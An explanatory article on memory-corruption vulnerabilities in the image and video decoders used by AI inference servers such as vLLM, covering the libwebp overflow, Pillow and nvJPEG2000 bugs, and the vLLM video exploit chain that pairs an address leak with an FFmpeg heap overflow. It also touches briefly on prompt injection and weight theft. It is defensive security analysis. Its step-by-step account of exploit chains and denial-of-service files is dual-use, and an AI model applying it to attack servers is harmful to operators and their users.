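# Memory-corruption attacks on AI model servers and image decoders, and the theft of model weights

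## How an image reaches a model, and what memory corruption is

A picture sent to a chatbot can put the model at risk through the software that processes the picture first. A multimodal model, meaning one that takes images, audio or video as well as text, receives arrays of numbers rather than a JPEG file. Ordinary programs produce those numbers by fetching the file, decompressing it, resizing the image and rescaling its values, which is called preprocessing. Much of this code is written in C or C++, where a small mistake about the length of some data can cause memory corruption, meaning that the program writes to memory it should not write to. In the worst case, a file built to trigger this can give its sender control of the program. The program runs on or close to the machines that hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights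 can run the model.

An inference server is the software that receives requests, runs them through a model and returns the answers. vLLM, an open-source server from the University of California, Berkeley, is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied vLLM and four other engines in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They describe a common chain of parts, from a request parser through an input processor to a hardware adapter. Their account focuses on text, and handling images adds a good deal of software at the start of that chain. The big closed laboratories do not publish their serving code, so we can only guess how closely it resembles vLLM's.

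### From the web request to the GPU

A request reaches vLLM over HTTP, the protocol of the web. According to *vLLM V1*, an independent walkthrough of the source code, the Uvicorn web server accepts the connection, the FastAPI framework routes the request to the right function, and the Pydantic library checks its fields. Programmers work with all three in Python. NVIDIA's Dynamo serving system instead has a default front end written in Rust, a language whose rules prevent most memory corruption.

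A user can either include the whole image file in the request as base64 text, which encodes every three bytes as four printable characters, or give a web link from which the server downloads the file. vLLM's media code handles both methods. For base64, it calls pybase64, a Python package built on a C library.

When a user sends an image as a link, the server connects to an address the user chose, which is a risk even before any decoding. vLLM's *Security* page warns that such a link can point to services inside the operator's own network, or to a file large enough to exhaust the server's memory. vLLM stops a download at 256 MB by default. An operator can also restrict links to a list of approved domains, but if the list is empty, the code accepts any domain. NVIDIA's Dynamo is stricter, and by default refuses plain http links and hostnames that resolve to private addresses.

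Either way the server now has a run of compressed bytes and needs a decoder, the code that turns a compressed image, video or audio file into raw pixels or samples. For still images vLLM uses Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, and the function that does so is short:

1. Pillow opens the bytes and reads the width and height.
2. vLLM multiplies the two and rejects the image if the product exceeds a limit, by default 178,956,970 pixels.
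3. Pillow decompresses the pixels.
4. vLLM converts the result to RGB, with three bytes for each pixel, and by default puts white behind any transparent areas.

The pixel limit guards against small files that unpack into gigabytes, but not against bugs in the code that decompresses a modest-sized picture.

Pillow is a Python library that relies on external C libraries. Pillow's *Building from source* lists libjpeg for JPEG, zlib for compressed PNG, libtiff for TIFF, libwebp for WebP, OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000, and libavif for AVIF, which wraps further decoders such as dav1d or libaom. One line of Python that loads an image can therefore run a lot of C code on bytes from a stranger. The stranger can also influence which library runs, because vLLM's image code ignores the label on a base64 image, such as "image/jpeg", and Pillow works out the format from the bytes themselves.

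Video takes another route. *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers versions of vLLM that passed the video's bytes to OpenCV, a C++ computer vision library with a Python interface. OpenCV in turn relied on FFmpeg, a large collection of audio and video decoders written in C.

The decoded picture rarely has the size the model needs, so the server resizes it, usually on the CPU. Then comes normalising, which puts the pixel values into the range the model saw in training. For each colour channel the arithmetic is

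y = (x / 255 − mean) / standard deviation

where x is the stored value, from 0 to 255. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 0 becomes −1 and a value of 255 becomes 1. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers in the shape the model expects.

vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing* describes a recent change here. On the older path the CPU did all the arithmetic and sent the GPU two bytes for every value. For many models vLLM now sends the resized pixels as single bytes and normalises them on the GPU. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million colour values, so the transfer falls from six million bytes to three million. For some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models an operator can move the resizing to the GPU as well. None of this does much for security, because the decoding, where the server first interprets the attacker's bytes as a picture, stays on the CPU.

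vLLM divides the work among several operating-system processes, each with memory of its own. As vLLM's *Architecture Overview* explains, an API server process handles HTTP, splits text into tokens and loads media. It sends the prepared request through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to an engine core process, which schedules the work. Each GPU has a worker process that loads the weights and runs the model. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

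By default, the API server loads media in eight threads that share the same memory. A decoder that corrupts memory in one thread can therefore damage anything else in the API server, including other users' requests. The weights are in the worker processes, so taking over the API server process does not by itself give an attacker the full model.

The model is not involved until the tensor is on the GPU. There, an encoder turns the tensor into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of the picture, and the server merges these with the embeddings of the text. LLaVA, an open multimodal model, uses an encoder named CLIP (Red Hat, 2025). The language model then processes the combined sequence as it would process text.

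### Heap overflows and function pointers

A program's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. A buffer is a group of adjacent bytes that the program sets aside for some data. The heap is the region of memory from which a program takes buffers while it runs. Decoders use the heap constantly because the size of the buffer a picture needs depends on its dimensions, which the decoder must first read from the file.

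A pointer is a value that holds an address. A function pointer holds the address of a piece of code, and the program looks up that address and continues from there. Programs use function pointers when the choice of routine depends on circumstances. For example, a function pointer can specify which routine should release a buffer after use.

A small piece of memory inside an imaginary decoder might look like this:

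| Address | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 1000 to 1099 | a buffer for pixels, 100 bytes long |
| 1100 to 1107 | a function pointer with the value 5000 |
| 5000 onwards | the clean-up routine |

Suppose the file's header describes a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels, so the decoder sets aside a 100-byte buffer, but the compressed data unpack to 108 bytes. C doesn't check for this automatically. If the programmer forgot to compare the two sizes, the decoder writes the first 100 bytes into the buffer and the last eight over the function pointer. Writing past the end of a buffer in the heap is called a heap overflow.

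There may be no immediate effect. When the decoder finishes with the picture, it tries to call the clean-up routine. It reads the pointer at address 1100, finds a number other than 5000, and jumps to that address instead. The number came from the file, so whoever sent it has chosen what the program does next.

MITRE's *CWE-122*, the entry on heap overflows in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that the run-time system usually leaves many function pointers in memory even when the programmer used none. For example, C++ compilers generally implement object methods with function pointers.

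A program can overflow a buffer even if it checks the length of its input. In one of MITRE's examples, the program limits the length of an input string and sets aside four bytes of output for each character allowed. It then replaces every ampersand with a five-character code. A string with enough ampersands passes the check but overflows the buffer, because the program never checks the length of the output. Similarly, decompression turns a short input into a long output, and the program has to work out the output's size beforehand.

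Most overflows either overwrite something unimportant or make the program jump to an address with no code and crash. MITRE gives a crash as the general outcome, and for an inference server a crash means an outage. To do more than that, an attacker has to control both what the overflow overwrites and what it writes there. Modern systems normally block the execution of bytes in a data buffer, so attackers usually redirect the program to code already in memory, such as a library routine that starts other programs. An attacker who can use this over a network to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine has achieved remote code execution.

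### Address randomisation and information leaks

To redirect a program to existing code, an attacker needs that code's address. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes the address hard to know because the operating system places the program's code, libraries and heap at unpredictable positions each time it starts. The clean-up routine at 5000 in the table might be at 731,000 the next time the program starts.

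With n random bits there are 2ⁿ possible positions, so 30 bits give about a billion. An overflow that would work reliably on a fixed layout now depends on guessing the right position. A wrong guess will probably crash the process. The attacker then has to wait for a restart, which usually brings a new layout, and repeated crashes tend to attract attention.

The scheme's weakness is that it normally moves each library as one block. Distances within the block stay the same, so an attacker can measure them on their own copy of the software and then needs only one address from the server's copy to calculate the rest of that library's addresses. If routine B lies 2,000 bytes after routine A, and the attacker learns that A is at address 731,000 on the server, then B is at 733,000.

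A bug that reveals internal information of this kind to an attacker is an information leak. A common source is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a buffer. Suppose the decoder in the table never overwrites anything, but copies 108 bytes from its 100-byte buffer into its reply. The extra eight bytes are the function pointer, so the reply discloses the number 5000. According to MITRE, such a read can also expose cryptographic keys and personal data, so it can do harm even without an overflow.

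The stray bytes still have to get back to the attacker. A website that returns a thumbnail might return them as pixels. A model server would more likely pass them to the model as part of the picture and return only the model's text response to the user, which seems a poor way to recover an exact number. Error messages are a more direct channel. The vLLM vulnerability in OSV's entry combined a heap address leaked in an error message with a heap overflow in a video decoder.

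This is why security engineers treat randomisation as one layer among several. MITRE rates it as defence in depth and says it is not a complete solution, since exploits frequently use a bug that discloses addresses. It also cites research that got around randomisation without such a bug, by using a side channel (indirect traces of a program's activity).

### How this differs from adversarial images and prompt injection

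Most public discussion of dangerous images is about how they affect the model's behaviour. An adversarial image is a valid image with small changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that make the model misread it. Prompt injection puts instructions into the model's input, for instance as text in a screenshot, to try to make the model follow them. In both cases the decoder works correctly and the server's memory is not corrupted.

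A memory-corruption attack can succeed before the model receives any input, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent it. The file does not have to show a recognisable picture. Fixing the C library removes the vulnerability but does not protect the model against adversarial images.

Prompt injection, like memory corruption, can let an attacker run code if the operator allows the model to execute code. vLLM offers an optional demonstration tool that runs Python written by the model inside a Docker container. Its documentation warns that prompt injection may influence that Python and that the container has no network isolation by default. An attacker could therefore use the tool to reach internal services. This attack works only if the operator has set up the model's output to be executed, whereas exploiting a heap overflow doesn't require that setup.

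### What an attacker could want

The weights are the most obvious target. They are expensive to train, and a thief can run the model without paying for it or being monitored by the provider. User data may be easier to reach, since prompts, uploaded pictures and answers all pass through the API server. An attacker can also use stolen credentials, such as the keys a server uses to access storage or other machines, to get well beyond the first process.

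Some attackers may only want computing time, because GPUs are costly and a hijacked server can run someone else's jobs. Others may want to alter the model's answers by changing the weights or the text on its way back to users. Altering answers does not always require a memory bug. vLLM's documentation lists a function that updates the model's weights among those that work without the server's API key. Partly for that reason, the developers tell operators to put a filtering proxy in front of the server.

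These aims require moving very different amounts of data out of the operator's network. A stolen credential may be a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up roughly 810 GB, according to vLLM.

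## Why image and video decoders have memory bugs

A decoder uses values from the file to decide how much memory to request and where to write. These values include the width and height in the header, the positions of data blocks, the contents of lookup tables and the layout of the colour channels. They are consistent in an ordinary file, but an attacker can set each one separately. The programmer therefore has to check every combination that could cause harm, and missing one can be enough to allow a heap overflow.

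The need for speed makes memory bugs more likely. A decoder repeats its innermost steps millions of times for a single photograph, and a check at every step would slow it down. Programmers therefore tend to have the decoder calculate how much memory it needs once, at the start, and then write data without further checks. This is safe only if the calculation covers everything the later code can write.

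### The main kinds of bug

The calculation can go wrong in the multiplication itself. An unsigned 32-bit number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, and a larger result wraps round and starts again from zero, which is an integer overflow. A picture 40,000 pixels wide and 36,000 high, with three one-byte channels, needs

40,000 × 36,000 × 3 = 4,320,000,000 bytes

but in 32 bits the answer comes out as 25,032,704. A decoder that multiplies this way sets aside 25 MB and then tries to write 4.3 GB.

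vLLM would reject this particular picture, since its 1.44 billion pixels are far above the limit of about 179 million. However, that limit covers only the width and height, and a file contains many other numbers. Pillow decodes a picture in rectangles known as tiles, each with its own position. Coopersmith (2026), in *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990*, passed on the news that a PSD file (Adobe Photoshop's format) could produce a negative tile position and make Pillow write outside its buffer. Pillow's developers added a check, and the check turned out to have an integer overflow of its own, which they corrected two months later in Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026).

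A scaled-down example shows how such a check can fail. The largest value in signed 8-bit arithmetic is 127, so if a tile starts at position 120 and has a width of 10, its end position wraps round to −126 instead of reaching 130. A program that only tests whether the tile ends at or before position 100 will accept it. According to OSV's *GHSA-pwv6-vv43-88gr* (2026), the real bug could lead to a crash or code execution.

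Lookup tables can overflow when the file supplies more entries than the programmer expected. Some formats store a list of colours, called a palette, and then one small number per pixel to pick a colour from it. Suppose the decoder has room for 256 colours of three bytes each, or 768 bytes. If the file supplies 300 colours and the decoder copies them all, they take up 900 bytes, and the last 132 overwrite whatever is stored after the palette in memory.

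Video decoders usually store a frame as separate planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The eye is less sensitive to detail in colour, so the colour planes often have half the width and height. For a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte per value, the brightness plane takes 307,200 bytes and each colour plane takes 76,800. If a file can make the decoder write the brightness values into a colour plane, the decoder writes 230,400 bytes outside the buffer. The FFmpeg overflow behind vLLM's video vulnerability came from this kind of mismatch in its JPEG 2000 decoder.

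Memory bugs can also occur when a file's rows are spaced too closely for the width of the picture. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54058* (2026) describes such a bug in Pillow's reader for McIdas, a format for weather satellite images. The file gives a stride, the distance in bytes from the start of one row to the start of the next. Pillow checked that the number of rows times the stride fitted into the file, but not that the stride was at least as long as a row. With ten rows of 100 bytes and a stride of 10, a file with only 100 bytes of pixel data passes the check. The last row runs from byte 90 to byte 190, so Pillow reads 90 bytes past the end of the data, an out-of-bounds read, and turns them into pixels.

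A use after free can happen even when all the sizes are right. Suppose a video decoder keeps the previous frame in a 100-byte buffer at address 2000 because the next frame reuses parts of it. When the frame size changes mid-stream, the decoder releases the buffer but keeps an old pointer to it. The program then gives addresses 2000 to 2099 to another part of the server, which stores a function pointer there. When the decoder writes through the old pointer, it overwrites the function pointer. A length check would not catch this because the write stays within the original 100 bytes.

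### The libwebp vulnerability of 2023

The best-known recent example is CVE-2023-4863, a heap overflow in libwebp, Google's library for the WebP image format. The programmers had carefully calculated the buffer size, and it was correct for every valid file. *The WebP 0day*, a technical analysis by the security company Isosceles, explains what went wrong.

Lossless WebP images use Huffman coding, which gives common values short bit patterns and rare values long ones. The file includes the lengths of these patterns so that the decoder can rebuild the code. For speed, libwebp turns the code into lookup tables. It looks up the first eight bits in a first-level table, which has 2⁸ = 256 entries. WebP allows patterns of up to 15 bits, and for those longer than eight, the first-level table points to a second-level table. The memory needed for the second-level tables depends on the pattern lengths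 in the file.

libwebp placed five such tables one after another in a single buffer, and took the size of the buffer from a fixed list. Its programmers had calculated the list with *enough*, a tool by Mark Adler that finds the largest table any valid code can require. For the last of the five tables, with an alphabet of 40 symbols, the answer is 410 entries. Isosceles went through all the valid codes for that alphabet and found none that needed more.

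The overflow was possible because libwebp wrote the entries into the buffer before checking whether the code was valid. An invalid code can need more room than any valid one. If the first four tables filled their share of the buffer, an invalid fifth could run past the end before libwebp rejected it. In one test with an 11,816-byte buffer, Isosceles found inputs that wrote as far as 400 bytes past the end. An attacker has only partial control over the values written there, but Isosceles judged that the bug "definitely looks exploitable".

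*CVE-2023-5129*, a withdrawn duplicate entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, instead attributes the overflow to a list of sizes that allowed for first-level tables but not second-level ones. This is hard to reconcile with the calculated size for the 40-symbol alphabet, which was 410 entries, because a first-level table has only 256. Isosceles also reproduced the sizes in the list with Adler's tool, so its explanation is more convincing.

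Google's fix runs the table-building routine an extra time. Rabaud (2023), in *Fix OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable*, explains that the first run checks the data, and that the decoder requests more memory if a valid table does not fit. Isosceles found no valid table that would need the extra memory. The first run stops the attack because it writes nothing and rejects the invalid code.

Someone had used the bug before Google knew of it. Apple's security team reported it on 6 September 2023, and when Google updated its Chrome browser five days later, Google warned that an exploit already existed. Around the same time, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found an attack on the iPhone of someone working for a Washington-based civil society organisation. The attack arrived through iMessage and required no tap from the victim. Citizen Lab attributed it to Pegasus, the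 spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Apple fixed an image-parsing bug in response, and Isosceles thinks this was probably the libwebp bug. That is a good guess, but the only evidence is the timing and the fact that Apple's image framework had recently begun to support WebP.

The affected products would be hard to count, because many programs contain a copy of libwebp that their users don't know about. Chrome and Firefox both needed updates. Mozilla's bug report, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, refers to fixes in Firefox 117.0.1 and two extended support releases. Isosceles expected Android to be vulnerable too, since Android's standard image decoder uses the library. GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) lists a package for Rust programs, which suggests that code in a memory-safe language could inherit the bug by calling libwebp. GitLab has a separate entry for Magick.NET, an image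 package for Microsoft's .NET. Google had fuzzed the library's lossless code extensively without finding the bug.

### One call, many formats

People mostly send chatbots JPEG and PNG files, but a program that calls Pillow's general "open image" function accepts many other formats. Pillow identifies a file's format from its bytes, not its label, so a bug in the Photoshop (PSD) reader can affect a server whose operator never considered Photoshop files. OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) mentions that a program can keep PSD files out by passing Pillow a list of permitted formats. The image-loading steps in vLLM set no such list, so PSD files should get through.

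A few formats have readers that an uploaded file can't trigger by itself. For example, Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) notes that a program has to call the reader for the old GD format explicitly. Since version 12.2.0, Pillow has also used the file extension to load only the reader it needs. This makes opening a picture faster but shouldn't count as a security measure, because an upload held in the server's memory has no file extension.

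Video gives an attacker even more decoders to choose from. A video file is a container, and the pictures inside it may use any of many codecs, the schemes for compressing video and audio. FFmpeg reads the container, identifies the codec and starts the matching decoder. vLLM supports four libraries for decoding video, and its video loaders use OpenCV by default. At least one loader checks the number of pixels per frame, but only after OpenCV has opened the file and FFmpeg has parsed some of the attacker's bytes.

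NVIDIA's *Video Decode GPU Requirements* describes a narrower setup in Dynamo, where the GPU's video hardware decodes the two most common codecs, H.264 and H.265. For VP8 and VP9, Dynamo can use a reduced build of FFmpeg that leaves out the decoders for H.264, H.265 and AV1. Operators who want more decoders must install them separately because, according to NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders*, a deployment that supports more codecs should show this in its configuration.

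### Private copies of the same library

Updating the operating system, the usual fix for a bug like the one in libwebp, can leave the vulnerable code in place on a Python server. Python packages usually come from PyPI, the public package index, as wheels, which are archives that can include compiled C libraries. A package that includes its own copy of a library uses that copy, which a system update doesn't change.

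According to Miggo's *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3*, opencv-python-headless, the version of OpenCV for servers without a display, contained a vulnerable libwebp until release 4.8.1.78. A model server with Pillow and OpenCV could therefore have had three copies of libwebp, one from the operating system and one in each package, each needing a separate update. Container images, which package a server with its dependencies, add to the problem because the libraries inside stay the same until someone rebuilds the image.

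Linux distributions also maintain their own Pillow packages and update them on a different schedule. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2026:48021] Important* (2026) delivered the McIdas fix on 31 July 2026, 30 days after Pillow's own release. Debian adds security fixes to older versions, so its version numbers can be misleading. Debian's *CVE-2026-25990* lists a patched package numbered 11.1.0, although Pillow first fixed the PSD bug in 12.1.1. A scanner that checked only the version number would wrongly flag Debian's package as vulnerable. A scan of only system packages would miss an old Pillow wheel.

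Since July 2026, Pillow's wheels have included a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of their components. Operators can read the list to see which version of libwebp a wheel contains, but they still have to install a newer wheel themselves to update it.

### Decoders on the GPU

Some operators decode pictures on the GPU for speed. This requires different libraries, and NVIDIA's have had similar bugs. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its JPEG library, nvJPEG, splits the work between the CPU and the GPU and reads its input from the CPU's memory. The attacker's file therefore still passes through ordinary software on the host.

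In February 2025 Cisco's security research group, Talos, disclosed three memory-corruption bugs in nvJPEG2000, NVIDIA's library for JPEG 2000. This format stores a picture at several resolutions, and a field in the file gives the number of steps between them. *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 Ndecomp heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2025) describes how a crafted file could use this field to overwrite neighbouring heap memory. *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 Default Coding Styles Ndecomp buffer overflow vulnerability* (2025) covers an overflow involving the same parameter in another part of the format. *NVIDIA nvJPEG2000 Coding Style Component index out-of-bounds write vulnerability* (2025) covers the third bug, which involves the number that identifies a colour component. Talos considered code execution possible in all three cases.

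Talos rated the severity of the second overflow 9.8 out of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0145* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 6.8. Talos assumed that the file arrives over a network and that nobody has to click on anything, which seems right for a service that automatically decodes whatever strangers upload.

The nvJPEG bugs that NVIDIA disclosed in September 2025 look milder. OSV's *CVE-2025-23275* (2025) describes a write outside a buffer in GPU memory, which certain image dimensions could trigger. The bug is listed as able to cause a crash and disclose information, and the attacker needs a local account. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23272* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds read from a crafted JPEG, with a severity score of 5.7. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23274* describes a typical integer overflow, in which the image dimensions overflow the calculation of an array index.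 This flaw affects only JPEG encoding, so a server that only reads JPEGs would not run the faulty code.

### What an upload to vLLM can reach

For a particular server, whether the faulty code runs matters more than the bug's severity score. Several recent Pillow bugs sound serious but depend on operations that a model server doesn't perform on an upload. OSV's *GHSA-xg8h-j46f-w952* (2025), for instance, is a heap overflow that occurs only when a program saves a picture in the DDS format. Pillow's July 2026 release fixed out-of-bounds writes in its functions for filtering, pasting and colour conversion. These involve unusually large sizes or mismatched image modes, which normally come from the program that calls Pillow, not from the uploaded file.

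The table assumes a vLLM server with default settings and libraries that lack the relevant fix.

| Bug | Can an upload reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, PSD tile positions (2026) | Yes | Pillow chooses the reader from the bytes |
| Pillow, McIdas stride (2026) | No | The bug needs an image opened by filename, and vLLM opens uploads from memory |
| Pillow, DDS overflow (2025) | No | It occurs only on saving |
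| Pillow, filtering, pasting and colour conversion (2026) | Probably not | The program normally supplies the sizes and modes |
| FFmpeg, JPEG 2000 overflow (2026) | Yes, if the model accepts video | The affected vLLM versions pass video to FFmpeg through OpenCV |
| nvJPEG and nvJPEG2000 (2025) | No | vLLM decodes still images with Pillow |

The answers depend on the server's software. A company that had moved its image decoding to NVIDIA's libraries would avoid the PSD bug but might have exposed itself to the JPEG 2000 bugs.

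### Running out of memory or time

An attacker who only wants to stop the server can do so without corrupting its memory by sending a decompression bomb, a small file that unpacks into a very large amount of data. PNG compression can shrink long runs of identical bytes about a thousandfold. A plain white picture of 13,000 by 13,000 pixels takes up 507 MB once decoded, but the file may be only about half a megabyte. At 169 million pixels, it is just under vLLM's limit. If eight arrive together, one for each media-loading thread, the pixels alone need about 4 GB, and resizing or converting them takes more.

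Limits on the number of pixels can also fail to prevent excessive memory use when a file contains more data than its picture needs. FITS, a format astronomers use, can contain data compressed with gzip. From version 10.3.0 until 12.2.0, Pillow unpacked all of that data, so a file could describe a tiny picture, pass the pixel limit, and still fill the memory. Pillow now stops once it has as much data as the picture needs. For JPEG 2000, an earlier security fix introduced a mistake that could make Pillow use far too much memory, which the developers did not correct until July 2026.

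A negative byte count in an EPS file could also send Pillow backwards through the file in an endless loop. Eight such files might be enough to stop a vLLM server with eight loading threads from accepting more images.

vLLM had a gap of its own in how it handled video. Besides ordinary video files, it accepts a video as a series of JPEG pictures in base64 text, with commas between them. For ordinary files it takes 32 frames by default. NixOS's *vLLM Affected by Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count* explains that the code for the base64 series never applied this limit. It split the text at the commas and decoded every picture it found, so a single request with thousands of frames could exhaust the memory and crash the server. One frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 MB after decoding. The default 32 frames come to about 200 MB, while 5,000 would need 31 GB.

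Each JPEG in such a request can be valid and well below the pixel limit, and a decoder with no memory bugs would not prevent the attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) states that an attacker needs no login and can send the request through vLLM's normal chat interface. NixOS lists the flaw as requiring at least a basic account and scores it 6.5, while OSV scores it 7.5. In practice, whether an attacker needs access credentials depends on whether the operator requires a key. vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.19.0.

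## From a video link to code execution in vLLM

In February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed a vulnerability that let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it a link to a video. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-22778, affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes an attack that uses two bugs in turn. A broken image makes the server reveal a memory address, and a malformed video then overflows a buffer in the heap.

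### An address in an error message

The attack begins when vLLM receives bytes that are not an image. vLLM wraps them in a Python object that behaves like an open file and passes it to Pillow. Pillow cannot identify the format and raises an error. The error message includes Python's standard description of the object, which gives its type and memory address. vLLM copied the whole message, including the address, into its reply to the user.

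Pillow's behavior here was normal. The address is harmless on a programmer's own laptop and occasionally useful for debugging, but it became an information leak because vLLM sent it to untrusted users.

The leaked address is in the heap, but the attacker needs the address of code in the C library. On the system in the advisory, the distance between the two was predictable enough to narrow the search from about 4 billion possible positions (roughly 2³²) to about 8 (2³), so the leak revealed about 29 of the 32 unknown bits. The same API server process loads images and videos, so an address leaked by a failed image is still useful for the video.

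To see how much this matters, suppose that every wrong guess crashes the server and that a restart takes one minute. Trying 4.3 billion positions would take about 8,000 years. With eight candidates, each guess has a one in eight chance, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

Restarting the server changes its memory layout, but the attacker can learn the new address by sending another broken image. The attacker would probably still cause a few crashes, which an attentive operator could notice.

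### Brightness data in a colour buffer

The second request contains a link to a video. vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, which hands it to its bundled copy of FFmpeg. The frames are JPEG 2000 images, so FFmpeg runs its JPEG 2000 decoder.

A JPEG 2000 file can include a channel definition, a short field that specifies what each stored channel represents. This is useful when the channels are stored in an unusual order. FFmpeg sized its buffers according to the order in which the file stored the channels, but followed the channel definition when it wrote the pixels. A file could therefore make FFmpeg write full-size brightness data into a colour buffer with half the width and half the height.

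For the advisory's example of a picture 150 pixels wide and 64 high, with one byte per value, the sizes are:

- brightness data: 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes
- colour buffer: 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes
- overflow: 9,600 − 2,400 = 7,200 bytes

For width W and height H, the overflow is

W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H

The overflow grows in proportion to the number of pixels, not "exponentially" as the advisory says. Doubling both sides to 300 × 128 quadruples the number of pixels, which quadruples the overflow to 28,800 bytes. The mistake has little practical importance because even the small picture overflows far enough.

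The formula is also only approximate, since it ignores padding. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), an AI-generated summary of Google's report on an FFmpeg bug, gives an example with 64 × 32 pixels. The formula predicts an overflow of 1,536 bytes, but the summary gives 1,024. The buffer sizes in the summary suggest that padding explains the difference. The colour data need only 32 × 16 = 512 bytes, but the colour buffer has 1,103. If FFmpeg pads each row from 32 bytes to 64, the rows take up 1,024 bytes, leaving 79 spare bytes at the end. The brightness buffer, at 2,127 bytes, also has 79 more than its data need.

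An overflow of this size can reach many other objects in the heap. In the advisory's example, it overwrote a function pointer in one of them with the address of an existing C library routine, an address the attacker could work out from the leak. When the program next used the pointer, the routine ran a command of the attacker's choice with the permissions of the API server process. A sandbox around the decoder could have limited the damage.

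What lies beyond the colour buffer depends on the software build and the state of the heap at the time. OSV notes that other objects would also serve as targets, but an attacker might need to adapt the file to a particular installation. The score of 9.8 is based on a rating of low attack complexity, which seems fair if the attacker already has a working exploit but somewhat too low if they have to write one.

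### Which servers were exposed

Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* cites more than three million downloads of vLLM a month, but the number of exposed servers was probably much smaller than the title suggests. Downloads include automatic builds and repeated installations, and many servers run text-only models.

vLLM asks for no login by default, so anyone who could reach such a server over the network could attack it. An operator could require an API key, but OSV warns that the attack still worked through vLLM's "invocations" route, where the server processed the video without first requiring the key. An attacker needed only one unprotected route.

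Restricting links to approved domains would have blocked a video on the attacker's own website, but not one sent inside the request or uploaded to an approved site.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards for ease of use and stability. OX Security suggests that operators turn off video models until they can update, which is sensible if they don't need those models.

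### Whether this is FFmpeg's CVE-2025-9951

FFmpeg's developers had already fixed a very similar bug. The CVE Program's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) describes an overflow through the channel definition in FFmpeg versions before 8.0. The vLLM advisory does not mention this CVE and places the overflow in libopenjp2, the OpenJPEG library, which is separate from FFmpeg.

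Strong evidence suggests that the two are the same bug. Wiz describes brightness data going into a smaller colour buffer, as in vLLM. OpenCV's package contained FFmpeg 5.1, one of the affected versions. Red Hat states that the vLLM vulnerability depends on CVE-2025-9951.

The code of the fix also shows which library was at fault. *PR #21275 opened by charles*, a set of repairs for an older branch of FFmpeg, includes the fix for CVE-2025-9951 and credits Andy Nguyen with finding the bug. The fix changes FFmpeg's own JPEG 2000 decoder in two ways:

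1. The decoder checks that the channel definition contains the expected set of channels, and rejects the file if one is missing or appears twice.
2. It takes the new channel order into account when it works out which planes are full-size and which are smaller.

The second change matters most for the vLLM attack, because a file that swaps brightness and colour still contains every channel once and would pass the first check. The advisory's mention of libopenjp2 therefore looks like a mistake. If so, updating only OpenJPEG would not have fixed the flaw.

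### Two medium bugs and a critical attack

On its own, the FFmpeg bug caused little alarm. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9951 FFmpeg* (2025) rates it medium, and Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists it as a "Minor issue" with the fix postponed. Google scored it 7.2 (high) on version 4.0 of CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) also lists a score of 6.5 (medium) on the older version 3.1. The 6.5 is the better comparison with vLLM's 9.8, which also uses version 3.1.

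Both scores are based on an attack that works over a network, has low complexity, and requires neither an account nor a click from a user. They differ only in the expected harm. The 6.5 reflects no loss of confidentiality and limited damage to integrity and availability, whereas the 9.8 reflects severe harm to all three.

The lower score seems to understate the risk, because the FFmpeg record already warned of remote code execution, and an attacker who can run commands can read confidential data. The score can still be defended on the grounds that an overflow without an address leak usually causes a crash. The US cybersecurity agency CISA made a better assessment on 10 September 2025, a day after the CVE Program published the record. It noted that a proof of concept existed and that the technical impact could be total.

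The address leak also looks minor by itself. Kai Aizen, a security researcher who later found the same leak elsewhere in vLLM, scored it 5.3. An organisation that urgently patched only critical vulnerabilities could have left both bugs for later. Neither score reflected the combined risk to a server that returned addresses to strangers and decoded their videos.

### Five months between the two disclosures

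| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | FFmpeg's developers receive a report of the overflow |
| 5 August 2025 | Michael Niedermayer writes the FFmpeg fix |
| 9 September 2025 | The CVE Program publishes CVE-2025-9951 |
| 6 January 2026 | OpenCV's developers change their build files to use FFmpeg 8.0.1 |
| 9 January 2026 | vLLM's developers start removing addresses from error messages |
| 2 February 2026 | vLLM's developers disclose CVE-2026-22778 |

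The two disclosures were 146 days apart, and the FFmpeg fix was six months old by the time of the second. During those 146 days, anyone could read the fix and look for products that still contained the old decoder.

The number of projects involved helps explain the delay. FFmpeg's developers had to release a fixed version, OpenCV's had to build it into their package, vLLM's had to require the new package, and operators had to install it.

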